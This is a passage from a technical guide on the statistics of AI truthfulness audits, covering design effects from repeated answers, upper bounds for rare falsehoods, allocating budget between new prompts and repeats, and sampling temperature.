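| Miller, DROP | Text passage | 16 on average | 9.3 | about 0.5 |
| Miller, MGSM | Mathematics problem | 10 | 3.5 | about 0.3 |
| Miller, RACE-H | Text passage | 3 on average | 1.2 | about 0.1 |
| Żatuchin | Prompt | 20 | 5.9 | 0.26 |
| De Silva and colleagues | Maintenance rule | about 45 | 40 as published, probably nearer 10 | 0.90 as published, probably nearer 0.2 |
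| Zhang and Martinez | Answer under judgement | 10 | 5.5 to 9.4 | 0.50 to 0.93 |

Miller reports ratios of standard errors, which are 3.05 for DROP, 1.88 for MGSM and 1.10 for RACE-H. The design effects in the table are the squares of these ratios, and the values of ρ follow from the average cluster sizes. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading comprehension are probably too narrow. All three benchmarks measure accuracy, but in reading and arithmetic. Misreading a passage that contains the correct information is a different failure from having learned a false date. None of the ratios comes from repeated answers to one prompt, but Chandrahas mistakenly cites the threefold increase for DROP as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly.

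Żatuchin's design is closer to that of a truthfulness audit, although it measured whether a response named an individual professional, not whether it was accurate. It put 120 prompts to four models five times each on a single day, for 2,400 responses. With ρ = 0.258, these carried as much information as 407 independent responses, and repeating the same 120 prompts more times could raise that to at most about 465. This ρ was calculated across all four models together, and the models differed widely: one named somebody in 38% of its responses and another in only 9%. Such differences count as variation within a prompt, which lowers ρ, so ρ for a single model could well be higher.

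The design effect also varied between groups of prompts. It was 2.3 for prompts about Poland and 8.9 for those about the Baltic countries, with 20 responses per prompt in both cases. An auditor who publishes separate falsehood rates for, say, medical and legal questions should therefore calculate a separate design effect for each.

The maintenance benchmark comes closest to measuring factual accuracy, since its questions require knowing which repair fits which fault, although the model only chooses among given options. De Silva and colleagues report a mean ρ of 0.896 and an effective sample of about 130 out of 5,180 questions. These figures are hard to reconcile with their other results. If ρ were 0.9, most models would answer nearly all or nearly none of a given rule's questions correctly, but accuracy was exactly 0% or 100% for only 7.3% of rule-model pairs. The standard deviation of accuracy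 between rules averaged 0.222, a variance of about 0.05. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the total variance is 0.19, so ρ would be about a quarter at most.

De Silva and colleagues also calculated intervals with the rule as the unit. These were 3.2 times as wide as the simple ones, which implies a design effect of about 10. They describe the larger correction from the formula as a looser bound. Another possible explanation is that 0.896 is the reliability of a rule's average score over 45 questions, which is much higher than the correlation between two single questions. A correlation (ρ) of only 0.16 would be enough to produce that reliability. Either way, 10 is the more believable figure, and it is still large enough to matter. The two leading models did not differ significantly when compared by rule.

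Zhang and Martinez studied seven open models as graders. Each model decided whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, and gave ten verdicts per answer at a temperature of 0.7. On the dataset with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. An auditor who has a model grade every answer ten times will therefore remove few of its grading errors. Grading twenty times would hardly help. For the most consistent grader under the benchmark's standard instructions, it would raise the equivalent number of independent verdicts from 1.116 to 1.123.

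Ignoring the correlation also distorted the estimated error rates. Zhang and Martinez applied a standard statistical model that infers a grader's error rates from the agreement among its verdicts and assumes that the verdicts are independent once the true label is known. The model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of grader, instructions and dataset, because it treated consistent verdicts as accurate. Zhang and Martinez do not claim that their correlations carry over to other tasks.

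None of these studies reports ρ for one model's repeated answers to open factual questions, so the 0.6 in the invented audit is only an illustration. Auditors should estimate ρ from their own answers. If they have to use a value from another study for planning, they should take ρ and recalculate the design effect, because a design effect of 5.9 measured with 20 answers per prompt would be only 3.3 with ten.

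### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to pool all the answers and use the simple formula. A bootstrap that resamples single answers has the same fault, which is easy to overlook because the method looks sophisticated. Żatuchin found that, for the sources chatbots cited, such a bootstrap made the intervals about a third too narrow.

Auditors can also correct for clustering at too low a level, which leaves the interval too narrow. Suppose the 400 prompts in the invented audit were really 100 facts, each worded in four ways. Let the correlation be 0.6 between answers to the same wording and 0.4 between answers to different wordings of the same fact. Each answer shares its wording with nine others and its fact, but not its wording, with another 30, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 18.4. The 4,000 answers are then equivalent to about 217 independent ones, and the interval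 runs from 0.7% to 5.3%. An auditor who clustered by prompt would report 1.7% to 4.3%, because that correction ignores the correlation between different wordings of the same fact.

The design effect is also easy to confuse with its square root, the ratio of standard errors. Reading Miller's ratio of 3.05 for DROP as a design effect would make the 9,622 questions appear to be worth about 3,150 independent ones, when the right number is about 1,030. The opposite mistake makes intervals far too wide. In the invented audit, multiplying the width of the simple interval by the design effect, 6.4, instead of its square root, 2.5, would give a range from below zero to 6.4%.

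Finally, some auditors may correct for the correlation between answers twice, by averaging the answers within each prompt and then dividing the 400 averages by the design effect. That would give an effective sample of 63 instead of the correct 625.

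## Upper bounds when falsehoods are rare or clusters are few

The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap give usable bounds for the invented audit because 26 of its 400 prompts produced falsehoods. A more truthful model or a smaller audit may produce only two or three falsehoods, or none. Both methods then tend to set the upper bound too low, which makes it too easy for the model to pass.

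### Why the usual methods fail near zero

Suppose an auditor puts 100 independent prompts to a model once each and finds no false answers. The estimated rate is 0, so the standard error and the upper bound calculated from it are also 0. The bootstrap gives the same result, because resampling 100 true answers yields only true answers. Yet a model that answers falsely 1% of the time would produce no false answers in 37% of such audits (0.99 to the power of 100).

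For that model, the normal formula's 95% upper bound is therefore above the true rate in only 63% of audits. With 300 prompts, this rises only to 80%, because an audit that finds a single falsehood gives a bound of 0.88%, which is still below the true rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured such failures by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each test length (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They calculated intervals for all 80,000 data sets at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy. They plotted coverage but did not tabulate it. Coverage of the normal and bootstrap intervals was well below the stated confidence in small samples and approached it as the number of questions grew. Few of the simulated models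 had accuracies near 0 or 1, so the average probably understates the problem for a model that is rarely wrong.

Two older intervals avoid the collapse at zero. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of falsehoods or fewer. For no falsehoods in 100 independent answers, the one-sided upper bound is 2.6% with Wilson and 3.0% with Clopper-Pearson.

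Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval because Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than necessary. This is reasonable for research, where coverage that is right on average may be enough, but guaranteed coverage matters more for a certificate. If the true rate were just above 2.6%, the Wilson bound would be too low in about 7% of audits instead of the intended 5%. Clopper-Pearson keeps this error rate at or below 5% for every true rate if the answers are independent.

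### Few clusters

An audit based on 20 documents can contain thousands of answers but have only 20 clusters. With so few clusters, the margin of error is too narrow for two reasons. First, the clustered standard error is too small because it measures how far the clusters lie from their own average, and they lie closer to that average than to the true rate. Dividing by k(k − 1) instead of k² corrects this when clusters are of equal size. Second, the standard error is itself an uncertain estimate, so the multiplier of 1.645 is too low. It is usually replaced with one from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 1.73 for 20 clusters and 1.83 for ten. Together the two corrections widen the margin by 8% with 20 clusters, 17% with ten and 45% with five.

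Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that in very many applications standard clustered intervals contain the true value too rarely, and that this "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters. MacKinnon (2025) adds that nobody can know in general how many clusters are enough, because other features of the data can matter greatly.

In a truthfulness audit, one such feature is how concentrated the falsehoods are. Suppose a model has misunderstood one document in 20 and answers every question about it falsely. An audit of 20 randomly drawn documents will miss all such documents 36% of the time. It will then find no falsehoods and report a standard error of zero, so a larger multiplier will not widen the interval. With 50 documents, the common minimum mentioned earlier, the chance is also 36% if the model has misunderstood one document in 50. The number of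 clusters that contain falsehoods therefore matters as well as the total number of clusters.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated sets of 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters, with five questions in each. Each cluster had its own accuracy, which varied around the model's overall accuracy. Their settings imply an average ρ of about 0.6, the same as in the invented audit. With few clusters, the clustered normal interval still had coverage below its stated level. Only a Bayesian interval based on the clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size.

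That comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method. Bowyer and colleagues varied the distribution of the accuracies, but they always drew the simulated correlations from the distribution that the method assumed. They also wrote that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, so they did not test the Korn-Graubard interval, which health statisticians have used for years.

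### No falsehoods in 3,000 answers

Suppose an auditor puts 300 prompts to a model ten times each and finds no false answers. With n independent answers, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the rate p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is approximately 3/n. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Treating all 3,000 answers as independent gives an upper bound of 0.10%. Counting only the 300 prompts gives 0.99%.

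The second bound is valid for the rate per answer, however correlated the ten answers to a prompt are. Let q be the chance that a randomly drawn prompt gets at least one false answer in ten runs. If a given answer is false, at least one of the ten is false, so the chance p that an answer is false cannot exceed q. The prompts are independent, so the chance that none of the 300 produces a falsehood is (1 − q)^300. If p were above 0.99%, q would be too, and this chance would be below 5%. The bound of 0.99% is therefore too low in fewer than 5% of audits.

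Without further assumptions, the auditor cannot lower this bound. If each prompt either always or never produces a false answer, p equals q and the repeated answers add no information.

The same argument works when some answers are false, but the bound is then often much too high. In the invented audit, 26 of the 400 prompts produced at least one false answer, which gives an upper bound of 8.9% for the share of such prompts. That is also a valid upper bound for the rate per answer, but it treats every answer to those 26 prompts as false, although most of them usually produced true answers.

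### Choosing ρ without evidence

The gap between 0.10% and 0.99% depends on ρ, which the auditor cannot estimate from an audit that found no falsehoods. The variance between prompts and the variance within them are both zero, so the formula for ρ divides zero by zero. Kaur points out that any positive ρ makes a clean result more likely, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it would be if the same number of answers were independent.

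An auditor who wants a bound below 0.99% has to assume a value for ρ, or at least a maximum, before running the audit. An earlier audit of a similar model could supply one if it found enough falsehoods. The auditor must also assume how the risk of a false answer varies between prompts, because different patterns of variation can produce the same ρ.

A common choice is the beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own chance of producing a false answer and these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With M = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the chance that one prompt produces no false answers in m runs is

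Π(j = 0 to m − 1) [1 − pM/(M + j)]

where Π means that the m factors are multiplied together. Raising the result to the power of 300 and setting it equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound for p. A more pessimistic pattern has some prompts that never produce falsehoods, while all the others have the same chance of doing so, slightly above ρ. For a given ρ, no other pattern gives a higher bound. The auditor can also divide 3,000 by the design effect and use the resulting effective sample size as n in the formula for independent answers.

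| Assumed ρ | Beta-binomial | Worst pattern for this ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.3 | 0.23% | 0.31% | 0.37% |
| 0.6 | 0.41% | 0.60% | 0.64% |
| 0.9 | 0.77% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% |

The choice of bound doesn't affect a certificate with a 4% limit, because even the highest bound is far below that limit. With a 0.5% limit and ρ = 0.6, the model would pass under the beta-binomial model and fail under the other two methods. An auditor with no good evidence about ρ should use 0.99% as the upper bound.

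### The dispute over exact intervals

When an audit finds some falsehoods but not many, the auditor can estimate ρ and use it to calculate an upper bound with the Korn-Graubard method, which puts the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula. In the invented audit, 4,000 answers with a design effect of 6.4 become 625, and 120 falsehoods become 18.75. The formula works with fractions because the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound for x falsehoods in n answers is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which need not be whole numbers. The method also adjusts the effective sample size for the degrees of freedom, as SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, describes. With ten clusters, this adjustment reduces the effective sample size by about another fifth for a one-sided 95% bound.

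Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, made this method the standard for complex surveys at the American health statistics agency. In one example, an estimated 2.0% of non-Hispanic black children aged 8 to 17 had elevated blood pressure. The survey included 447 such children, but the effective sample size was 145. The normal interval would run from −0.3% to 4.3%, while the Korn-Graubard interval runs from 0.3% to 6.4%. Under the standard, this estimate is too imprecise to publish because the Korn-Graubard interval's width is more than three times the estimate. The standard also requires a statistical review of any estimate with fewer than eight degrees of freedom, since the estimated variance is then typically off by half or more.

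Kaur, writing in July 2026 about tests for harmful output, rejects using an effective sample size in the Clopper-Pearson formula. The formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is neither a whole number nor a count of trials. An effective sample size also matches only the variance, and two distributions with the same variance can have different tails. Kaur asks evaluators to report the ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval alongside one that models the correlation directly with a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations (GEE).

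GEE estimate the average rate without assuming how the risk varies between prompts, and take the standard error from the observed variation between clusters. When every prompt has ten answers and there are no other variables, this gives the same 3% and the same clustered standard error as before. But GEE usually build the interval on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then convert it back to a rate, so the interval can't go below zero and extends further above the estimate than below it.

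The methods give the following one-sided 95% upper bounds for the invented audit:

| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Normal formula, 4,000 independent answers | 3.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 4,000 independent answers | 3.5% |
| Clustered normal formula | 4.1% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 4.2% |
| GEE on the log-odds scale | 4.3% |
| Korn-Graubard | 4.4% |
| Beta-binomial, by maximum likelihood | 4.7% |

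Every method that accounts for clustering puts the upper bound above the 4% limit, so the dispute doesn't affect the verdict, though it would if the limit were 4.5%. The beta-binomial bound is the least trustworthy here because the model fits the data badly. It predicts about two prompts with exactly three false answers, but the audit has 20. It also raises the estimated rate from 3.0% to about 3.3%.

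Kaur is right that the Korn-Graubard interval loses the mathematical guarantee of the Clopper-Pearson interval, but the alternatives lack it too. The beta-binomial interval depends on an assumed distribution, and GEE needs many clusters. CDC's *Health, United States* describes the Korn-Graubard approach as generally conservative and as performing well for proportions near zero. It is a sensible default for an audit with some falsehoods, and the auditor should choose the method before seeing the results.

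None of these methods works when an audit finds no falsehoods. GEE give no interval because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, the beta-binomial model cannot estimate ρ, and the effective sample size is undefined. In this case, Parker and colleagues use the actual sample size and require a statistical review. This may do little harm in a survey that interviews each person once, but in an audit that repeats every prompt ten times, it would give the bound of 0.10%, which is valid only if ρ is zero.

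### Mixed models

A mixed model replaces the single falsehood rate with a separate risk for each prompt, and estimates how much these risks vary. In the version that Keller and colleagues use in NIST AI 800-3, the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the model's capability and the question's difficulty. Keller and colleagues treat the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. They tested this approach on simulated data and on results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

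When the statistical model's assumptions held, its estimates were similar to simple averages. Its intervals are narrower because it assumes a distribution and analyses many AI models together, each of which provides evidence about how hard a question is. An audit of one AI model benefits only from the assumed distribution.

Mixed models also separate the variance between questions from the variance within them. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which is about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which is about whether arguments are valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question and their performance differed more between questions, so ρ was higher than on the other task. The estimated difficulties can also reveal faulty questions, such as one that every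 model gets wrong because the answer key is wrong.

Assuming that difficulty follows a bell curve is riskier when falsehoods are rare. With an accuracy of 83%, there is plenty of data on how difficulty varies. But if only 1% of answers are false, most of the falsehoods may come from a few very hard prompts, and the estimate depends on whether the bell curve describes those prompts correctly. It probably doesn't if the model being audited is reliable on nearly everything but has learned a handful of false facts. With no falsehoods at all, an ordinary mixed model has the same problem as GEE, because the estimated log-odds have no finite value.

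### Hierarchical Bayesian models and the choice of prior

A Bayesian analysis gives a usable result even then, because it starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses which rates are plausible before the audit. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, an updated distribution from which the auditor can read the probability that the falsehood rate is below 4%. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework and software for such analyses from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They argue that probabilities are also more useful than point estimates for decisions near a limit, because an estimate of 24.9% or 25.1% does not show how sure anyone can be that the model is on one side of 25%.

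Their models are hierarchical, with repeated answers nested in questions and questions in topics. The estimate for one topic draws on the others, which is called partial pooling. Suppose an auditor tests 20 prompts on drug doses and four (20%) produce a false answer. If results from the other medical topics imply that rates are usually close to 3%, and this evidence counts as much as 100 further prompts, the pooled estimate is (3 + 4)/(100 + 20), or 5.8%. This is a better estimate than 20% if the four falsehoods were bad luck, but it hides most of the problem if the AI really is poor at drug doses. Partial pooling is suitable only when the topics are similar enough to provide evidence about each other, and an auditor who has reason to doubt this should analyse the suspect topic separately.

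Luettgau and colleagues also criticise averaging repeated answers before the analysis, because it discards the variation between runs and can make estimates overconfident. The objection doesn't apply to Miller's per-prompt averages when every prompt has the same number of answers, because these averages reproduce the clustered standard error. It matters when the number of answers differs between prompts or when the auditor wants to know how much of the variation comes from each level.

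The choice of prior can decide whether a model passes. Suppose an auditor gives a model 60 prompts, once each, and finds no falsehoods. Two standard priors are meant to express little prior knowledge. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. The 95% upper bound is 4.8% with the uniform prior and 3.1% with the Jeffreys prior, so a model held to a 4% limit fails with the uniform prior but passes with the Jeffreys prior. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which needs no prior, is 4.9%. Luettgau and colleagues list the choice of prior as a degree of freedom for the analyst.

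With repeated answers, the auditor also needs a prior for ρ, and an audit that finds no falsehoods provides almost no evidence to correct a bad prior. For the 300 prompts with ten true answers each, the clustered model of Bowyer and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 0.6% with its default priors. A prior concentrated near ρ = 0 would move the bound close to 0.1%, and one concentrated near ρ = 1 would move it close to 1%.

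Their published code is also poorly suited to this case. It draws 10,000 candidate rates evenly between 0 and 1 and weights them by how well they fit the data. Only about 100 of these will be below 1%, where almost all the plausible rates lie, so the bound will vary noticeably from one run of the code to the next. Drawing more candidates near zero would solve this problem, but the bound would still depend on the prior for ρ. An auditor who relies on such a bound should choose the prior before the audit and also report the bound of 0.99%, which doesn't depend on that prior.

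## Dividing the budget between new prompts and repeated answers

An auditor can narrow the interval by adding new prompts or by collecting more answers to the existing ones. New prompts cost more, but extra answers can raise the effective sample size only up to a limit. The best division of the budget depends on the two costs and on how much of the variance comes from differences between prompts and how much from differences between answers to the same prompt.

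### Variance between prompts and within them

Since ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts, the variance of a single score, σ², consists of a part between prompts, ρσ², and a part within them, (1 − ρ)σ². With k prompts and m answers to each,

variance of the estimated rate = ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/(km)

The first term comes from which prompts the auditor drew, and the second from how the model's answers varied from run to run. Adding new prompts shrinks both terms, but repeating the same prompts shrinks only the second. In the invented audit, the first term is 0.0000437 and the second is 0.0000029, so 94% of the remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts.

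Miller considers a model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the estimate by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can't exceed two thirds however many answers are collected. This example favors repeated answers because the model's correctness varies from run to run on many questions. With ρ = 0.6, two answers per question cut the variance by 20% and ten cut it by 36%, with a limit of 40%.

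For some multiple-choice prompts, the auditor can get the full benefit of repetition from a single run. If the model answers in one token, without reasoning first, and the service provides token probabilities, Miller suggests using the probability of the correct answer as the score, which removes the second term. This method does not work for the free-text answers that most truthfulness audits collect.

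In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeats help in practice. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each under two prompt templates, and an automatic judge tested the programs. For the 14 models with comparable settings, the median ρ was 0.74, with a range from 0.59 to 0.95. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. On average, about 80% of the problems were solved on either all five runs or none, which left few problems where repeats could add information.

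These correlations are between one model's answers to the same prompt, so they are closer to what an auditor needs than most of the earlier measurements. But writing a program is a different task from stating a fact, and Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3. They describe their results as specific to that setting and leave open whether they hold at higher temperatures.

### The best number of repeats

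Let c_p be the cost of a new prompt, including writing and fact-checking, and c_s the cost of generating and grading one answer. The audit then costs k(c_p + mc_s). For a fixed budget, the best m is the one that minimises the product of cost and variance, in which k cancels out:

(c_p + mc_s)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = ρc_p + (1 − ρ)c_s + mρc_s + (1 − ρ)c_p/m

The factor σ² is left out because it doesn't affect the choice. The first two terms on the right don't depend on m. The third rises with m and the fourth falls, and since their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

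m = √[(c_p/c_s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

The rule comes from survey design. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter's manual page for *clusOpt2*, a software function that calculates such allocations, cites a 1953 textbook by Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow. Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for language models.

Suppose that a new prompt takes 45 minutes of work and another answer takes five, so c_p = 9c_s. With ρ = 0.6, the best m is √6, or about 2.4. The table compares three ways of collecting 4,000 answers, with costs in units of c_s and upper bounds from the clustered normal formula for an estimated rate of 3%:

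| Design | Effective sample size | Upper bound | Cost | Cost per effective answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, 10 answers each | 625 | 4.1% | 7,600 | 12.2 |
| 2,000 prompts, 2 answers each | 2,500 | 3.6% | 22,000 | 8.8 |
| 4,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 4,000 | 3.4% | 40,000 | 10.0 |

The third design gives the most information but costs more than five times as much as the first. The second gives the most information for the money. Asking 500 prompts twice would be as informative as asking the original 400 ten times, and at these prices would cost 5,500 instead of 7,600.

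If the auditor spent the whole 7,600 on prompts asked twice, the audit would cover about 690 prompts, with an effective sample size of 863. An estimate of 3% would then have an upper bound of 3.96% by the clustered normal formula, which is just low enough to pass. By the more cautious Korn-Graubard method, the bound would still be about 4.1%, so the audit needed to be larger as well as better allocated.

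The exact number of repeats matters little near the optimum. Two and three answers per prompt are equally efficient here, and four cost only about 3% more for the same precision. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a medical example in which each subject costs 60 and each measurement 10. The study costs 12,180 with one measurement per subject and 8,400 with four. With three or five, it costs at most 3% more than with four.

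The ratio of the two costs matters more. With ρ = 0.6, a second answer is worth buying only if a new prompt costs more than three times as much as an answer. If the auditor can take questions and verified answers from an existing database, one answer per prompt is probably best. If experts write the prompts and software grades the answers for a few cents, the ratio could be in the hundreds. Ten answers per prompt would be best at a ratio of 150, so the original design is not always wasteful. If no new prompts are available, as with a finished benchmark, the auditor can follow Miller's advice to repeat each question until the variance within questions contributes little.

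The formula also applies to larger clusters. If the auditor draws documents and writes several questions from each, c_p is the cost of obtaining and reading a document, c_s is the cost of each additional question and its answer, and ρ is the correlation between answers to different questions from the same document. The United Nations' *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* describes the same trade-off for interviews, where clustering generally reduces costs but increases variance.

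How few clusters an auditor can use depends on the correlation within them, ρ. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* calculates pass/fail sampling plans for quality checks. With ρ = 0.01, two clusters of 13 samples and 20 clusters of one sample both keep the risks of a wrong pass and a wrong fail each below 10%. In one cost scenario, the first plan costs $1,260 and the second $10,200. An auditor can't save that much when answers within a cluster have a correlation of 0.6.

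### Why comparisons between models favour repeats

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, appears to support the opposite advice, recommending averaging several answers per question for most controlled experiments. Wang also separates the variance between questions ("data noise") from the variance within them ("prediction noise"), but does so for differences between models. For each pair of models, Wang subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question, then splits the variance of those differences.

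Across more than 100,000 pairs, the variation between answers was typically larger than the variation between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was usually less than half the standard error from the answers. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models normally has to be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

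Repeats help so much here because models tend to find the same questions hard. If both models usually fail a question, including it lowers both scores and barely changes the difference between them. Random variation in the answers doesn't cancel, because the two models generate their answers independently.

Suppose two models each have the variances of the invented audit, and the correlation between their risks of a false answer is 0.95 across prompts. Asking each prompt ten times instead of once would cut the variance of the difference between their falsehood rates by 84%. It would cut the variance of either model's own rate by only 36%, because no second model's results could cancel the effect of drawing hard prompts. A certificate compares one model with a fixed limit, so Wang's finding is no reason to use more repeats for it.

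*Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), the results page for Wang's paper, lists standard errors for 150 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. These figures imply that differences between tasks account for about 67% of the variance of a single model's score, but only about 1% of the variance of the difference between two models. The second percentage is so low that the compared models must have had very similar chances of success on each task.

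The finding generally holds at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, but at 0.2 the variation between questions was larger on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. All the tests measured correctness, and Wang did not correct for clusters of related questions.

Wang also found that a simple beta distribution describes how accuracy varies between questions. For a single model, this distribution implies that ρ is 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy. But more accurate models had more questions that they nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, which suggests that ρ is higher for them. A model that answers falsely only 3% of the time may therefore benefit even less from repeats than the average model in Wang's data.

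### When repeats are worth their cost anyway

To estimate ρ for planning, an auditor needs at least two answers to some prompts. One answer per prompt is enough to calculate a valid interval if the prompts are drawn independently, because the simple formula is then correct. Two or three answers per repeated prompt are usually enough to estimate ρ. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict ρ for the other half, the average error was 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08, because the remaining error came from the choice of problems.

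Repeats also reveal prompts on which the model fails only sometimes. This helps developers find and correct faults, even if it does little to improve the estimate of the failure rate.

*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes giving more repeats to the questions whose answers vary most. The auditor first asks every question a few times, then divides the remaining runs in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's scores. This method, called Neyman allocation, is efficient for measuring the average score over a fixed list of questions, but it can miss rare falsehoods. If a question has a 10% chance of getting a false answer, both answers in a two-run pilot will be true 81% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the question gets no further runs.

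This can also bias the rate. Suppose only prompts with one true and one false answer in the pilot get another 16 runs, and the auditor averages all the answers to each prompt. For a prompt with a 10% risk of a false answer, the estimate will average 3.6%. The auditor can avoid this bias by using the pilot only to decide how many further runs each prompt gets, giving every prompt at least one, and calculating the rate from the further runs alone.

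Repeats are most useful when the claim concerns the listed prompts themselves. For example, a ministry might want to certify a chatbot's answers to its 300 standard questions. There is then no wider population of prompts, so the first variance term disappears. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, with 880 programming tasks and five planned runs of each. To estimate the average over all 4,400 runs with a budget of only 1,100, they run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time.

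If all five runs of each task would agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator can't tell from one run whether they would. Running 220 tasks a second time provides a check, and if few of the second answers disagree with the first, a narrower interval is justified. In a test on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. The guarantee covers only the planned runs of the listed tasks, so an audit of a wider population still needs new prompts.

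A claim about each individual prompt requires many more repeats. Ten true answers in a row show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a false answer to that prompt is below 26%. Showing that the chance is below 5% takes 59 true answers in a row.

### From pilot to final sample size

Before the main audit, the auditor can calculate how many prompts it needs. Miller gives a sample-size formula for detecting a difference between two models. Adapted to one model and a fixed limit L, it becomes

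effective sample size = (z_α + z_β)² × L(1 − L)/(L − p)²

Here p is the falsehood rate that the auditor expects. The multiplier z_α is 1.645 for a 5% risk of passing a model whose true rate is at the limit, and z_β is 0.84 for a 20% risk of failing a model whose true rate is p. Using the variance at the limit, L(1 − L), instead of the smaller variance at p leaves some room for bounds such as Korn-Graubard. The procedure has five steps:

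1. Choose the limit, the expected rate and the two risks. For 4%, 3%, 5% and 20%, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 2,370. The original audit had 625, and it would have passed a model with a true rate of 3% less than half the time.

2. Run a pilot with perhaps 200 prompts drawn in the same way as those for the main audit, and ask each two or three times. Record the cost of each prompt and each answer, and estimate ρ. With a falsehood rate of 3%, perhaps ten of the 200 prompts will produce any false answers, so this estimate will probably be less accurate than the one Zhou and colleagues obtained.

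3. Put the costs and ρ into the formula for m and round the result to a whole number. In the example, this gives two.

4. Multiply the required effective sample size by ρ + (1 − ρ)/m to get the number of prompts. With ρ = 0.6 and two answers each, this is about 1,900 prompts, at a cost of 20,900. The auditor should also try a higher ρ. Even if ρ were 1, about 2,370 prompts would be enough, which is 25% more. With ten answers per prompt, the same mistake about ρ would require 56% more prompts, so a plan with few repeats is also less sensitive to a poor pilot.

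5. Fix the number of prompts and the method for the upper bound before the main audit begins, and calculate the bound from the main audit's own answers, not from the pilot's ρ. If the model narrowly fails, the auditor should not simply add prompts until it passes, because this gives a model above the limit extra chances to pass by luck.

The distance between the expected rate and the limit affects the required size of the audit far more than the number of repeats does. If the auditor expects a rate of 3.5% instead of 3%, the distance halves and the required number of prompts quadruples to about 7,600, each asked twice. At an expected rate of 2%, about 475 prompts are enough.

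## Run-to-run variation and the effect of temperature

The previous calculations took the variation between repeated answers to a prompt as given. Setting the temperature to 0 does not eliminate this variation in hosted models. It also changes what the audit measures, because a model's falsehood rate at temperature 0 can be quite different from its rate at the temperature its users get.

### How a model picks the next token

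A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the standard formula:

probability of token i = exp(y_i/T) / Σ(j) exp(y_j/T)

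Here y_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Changing T never changes which token is most probable, but it does change how much more probable that token is than the others. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities at temperature T is their ratio at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T.

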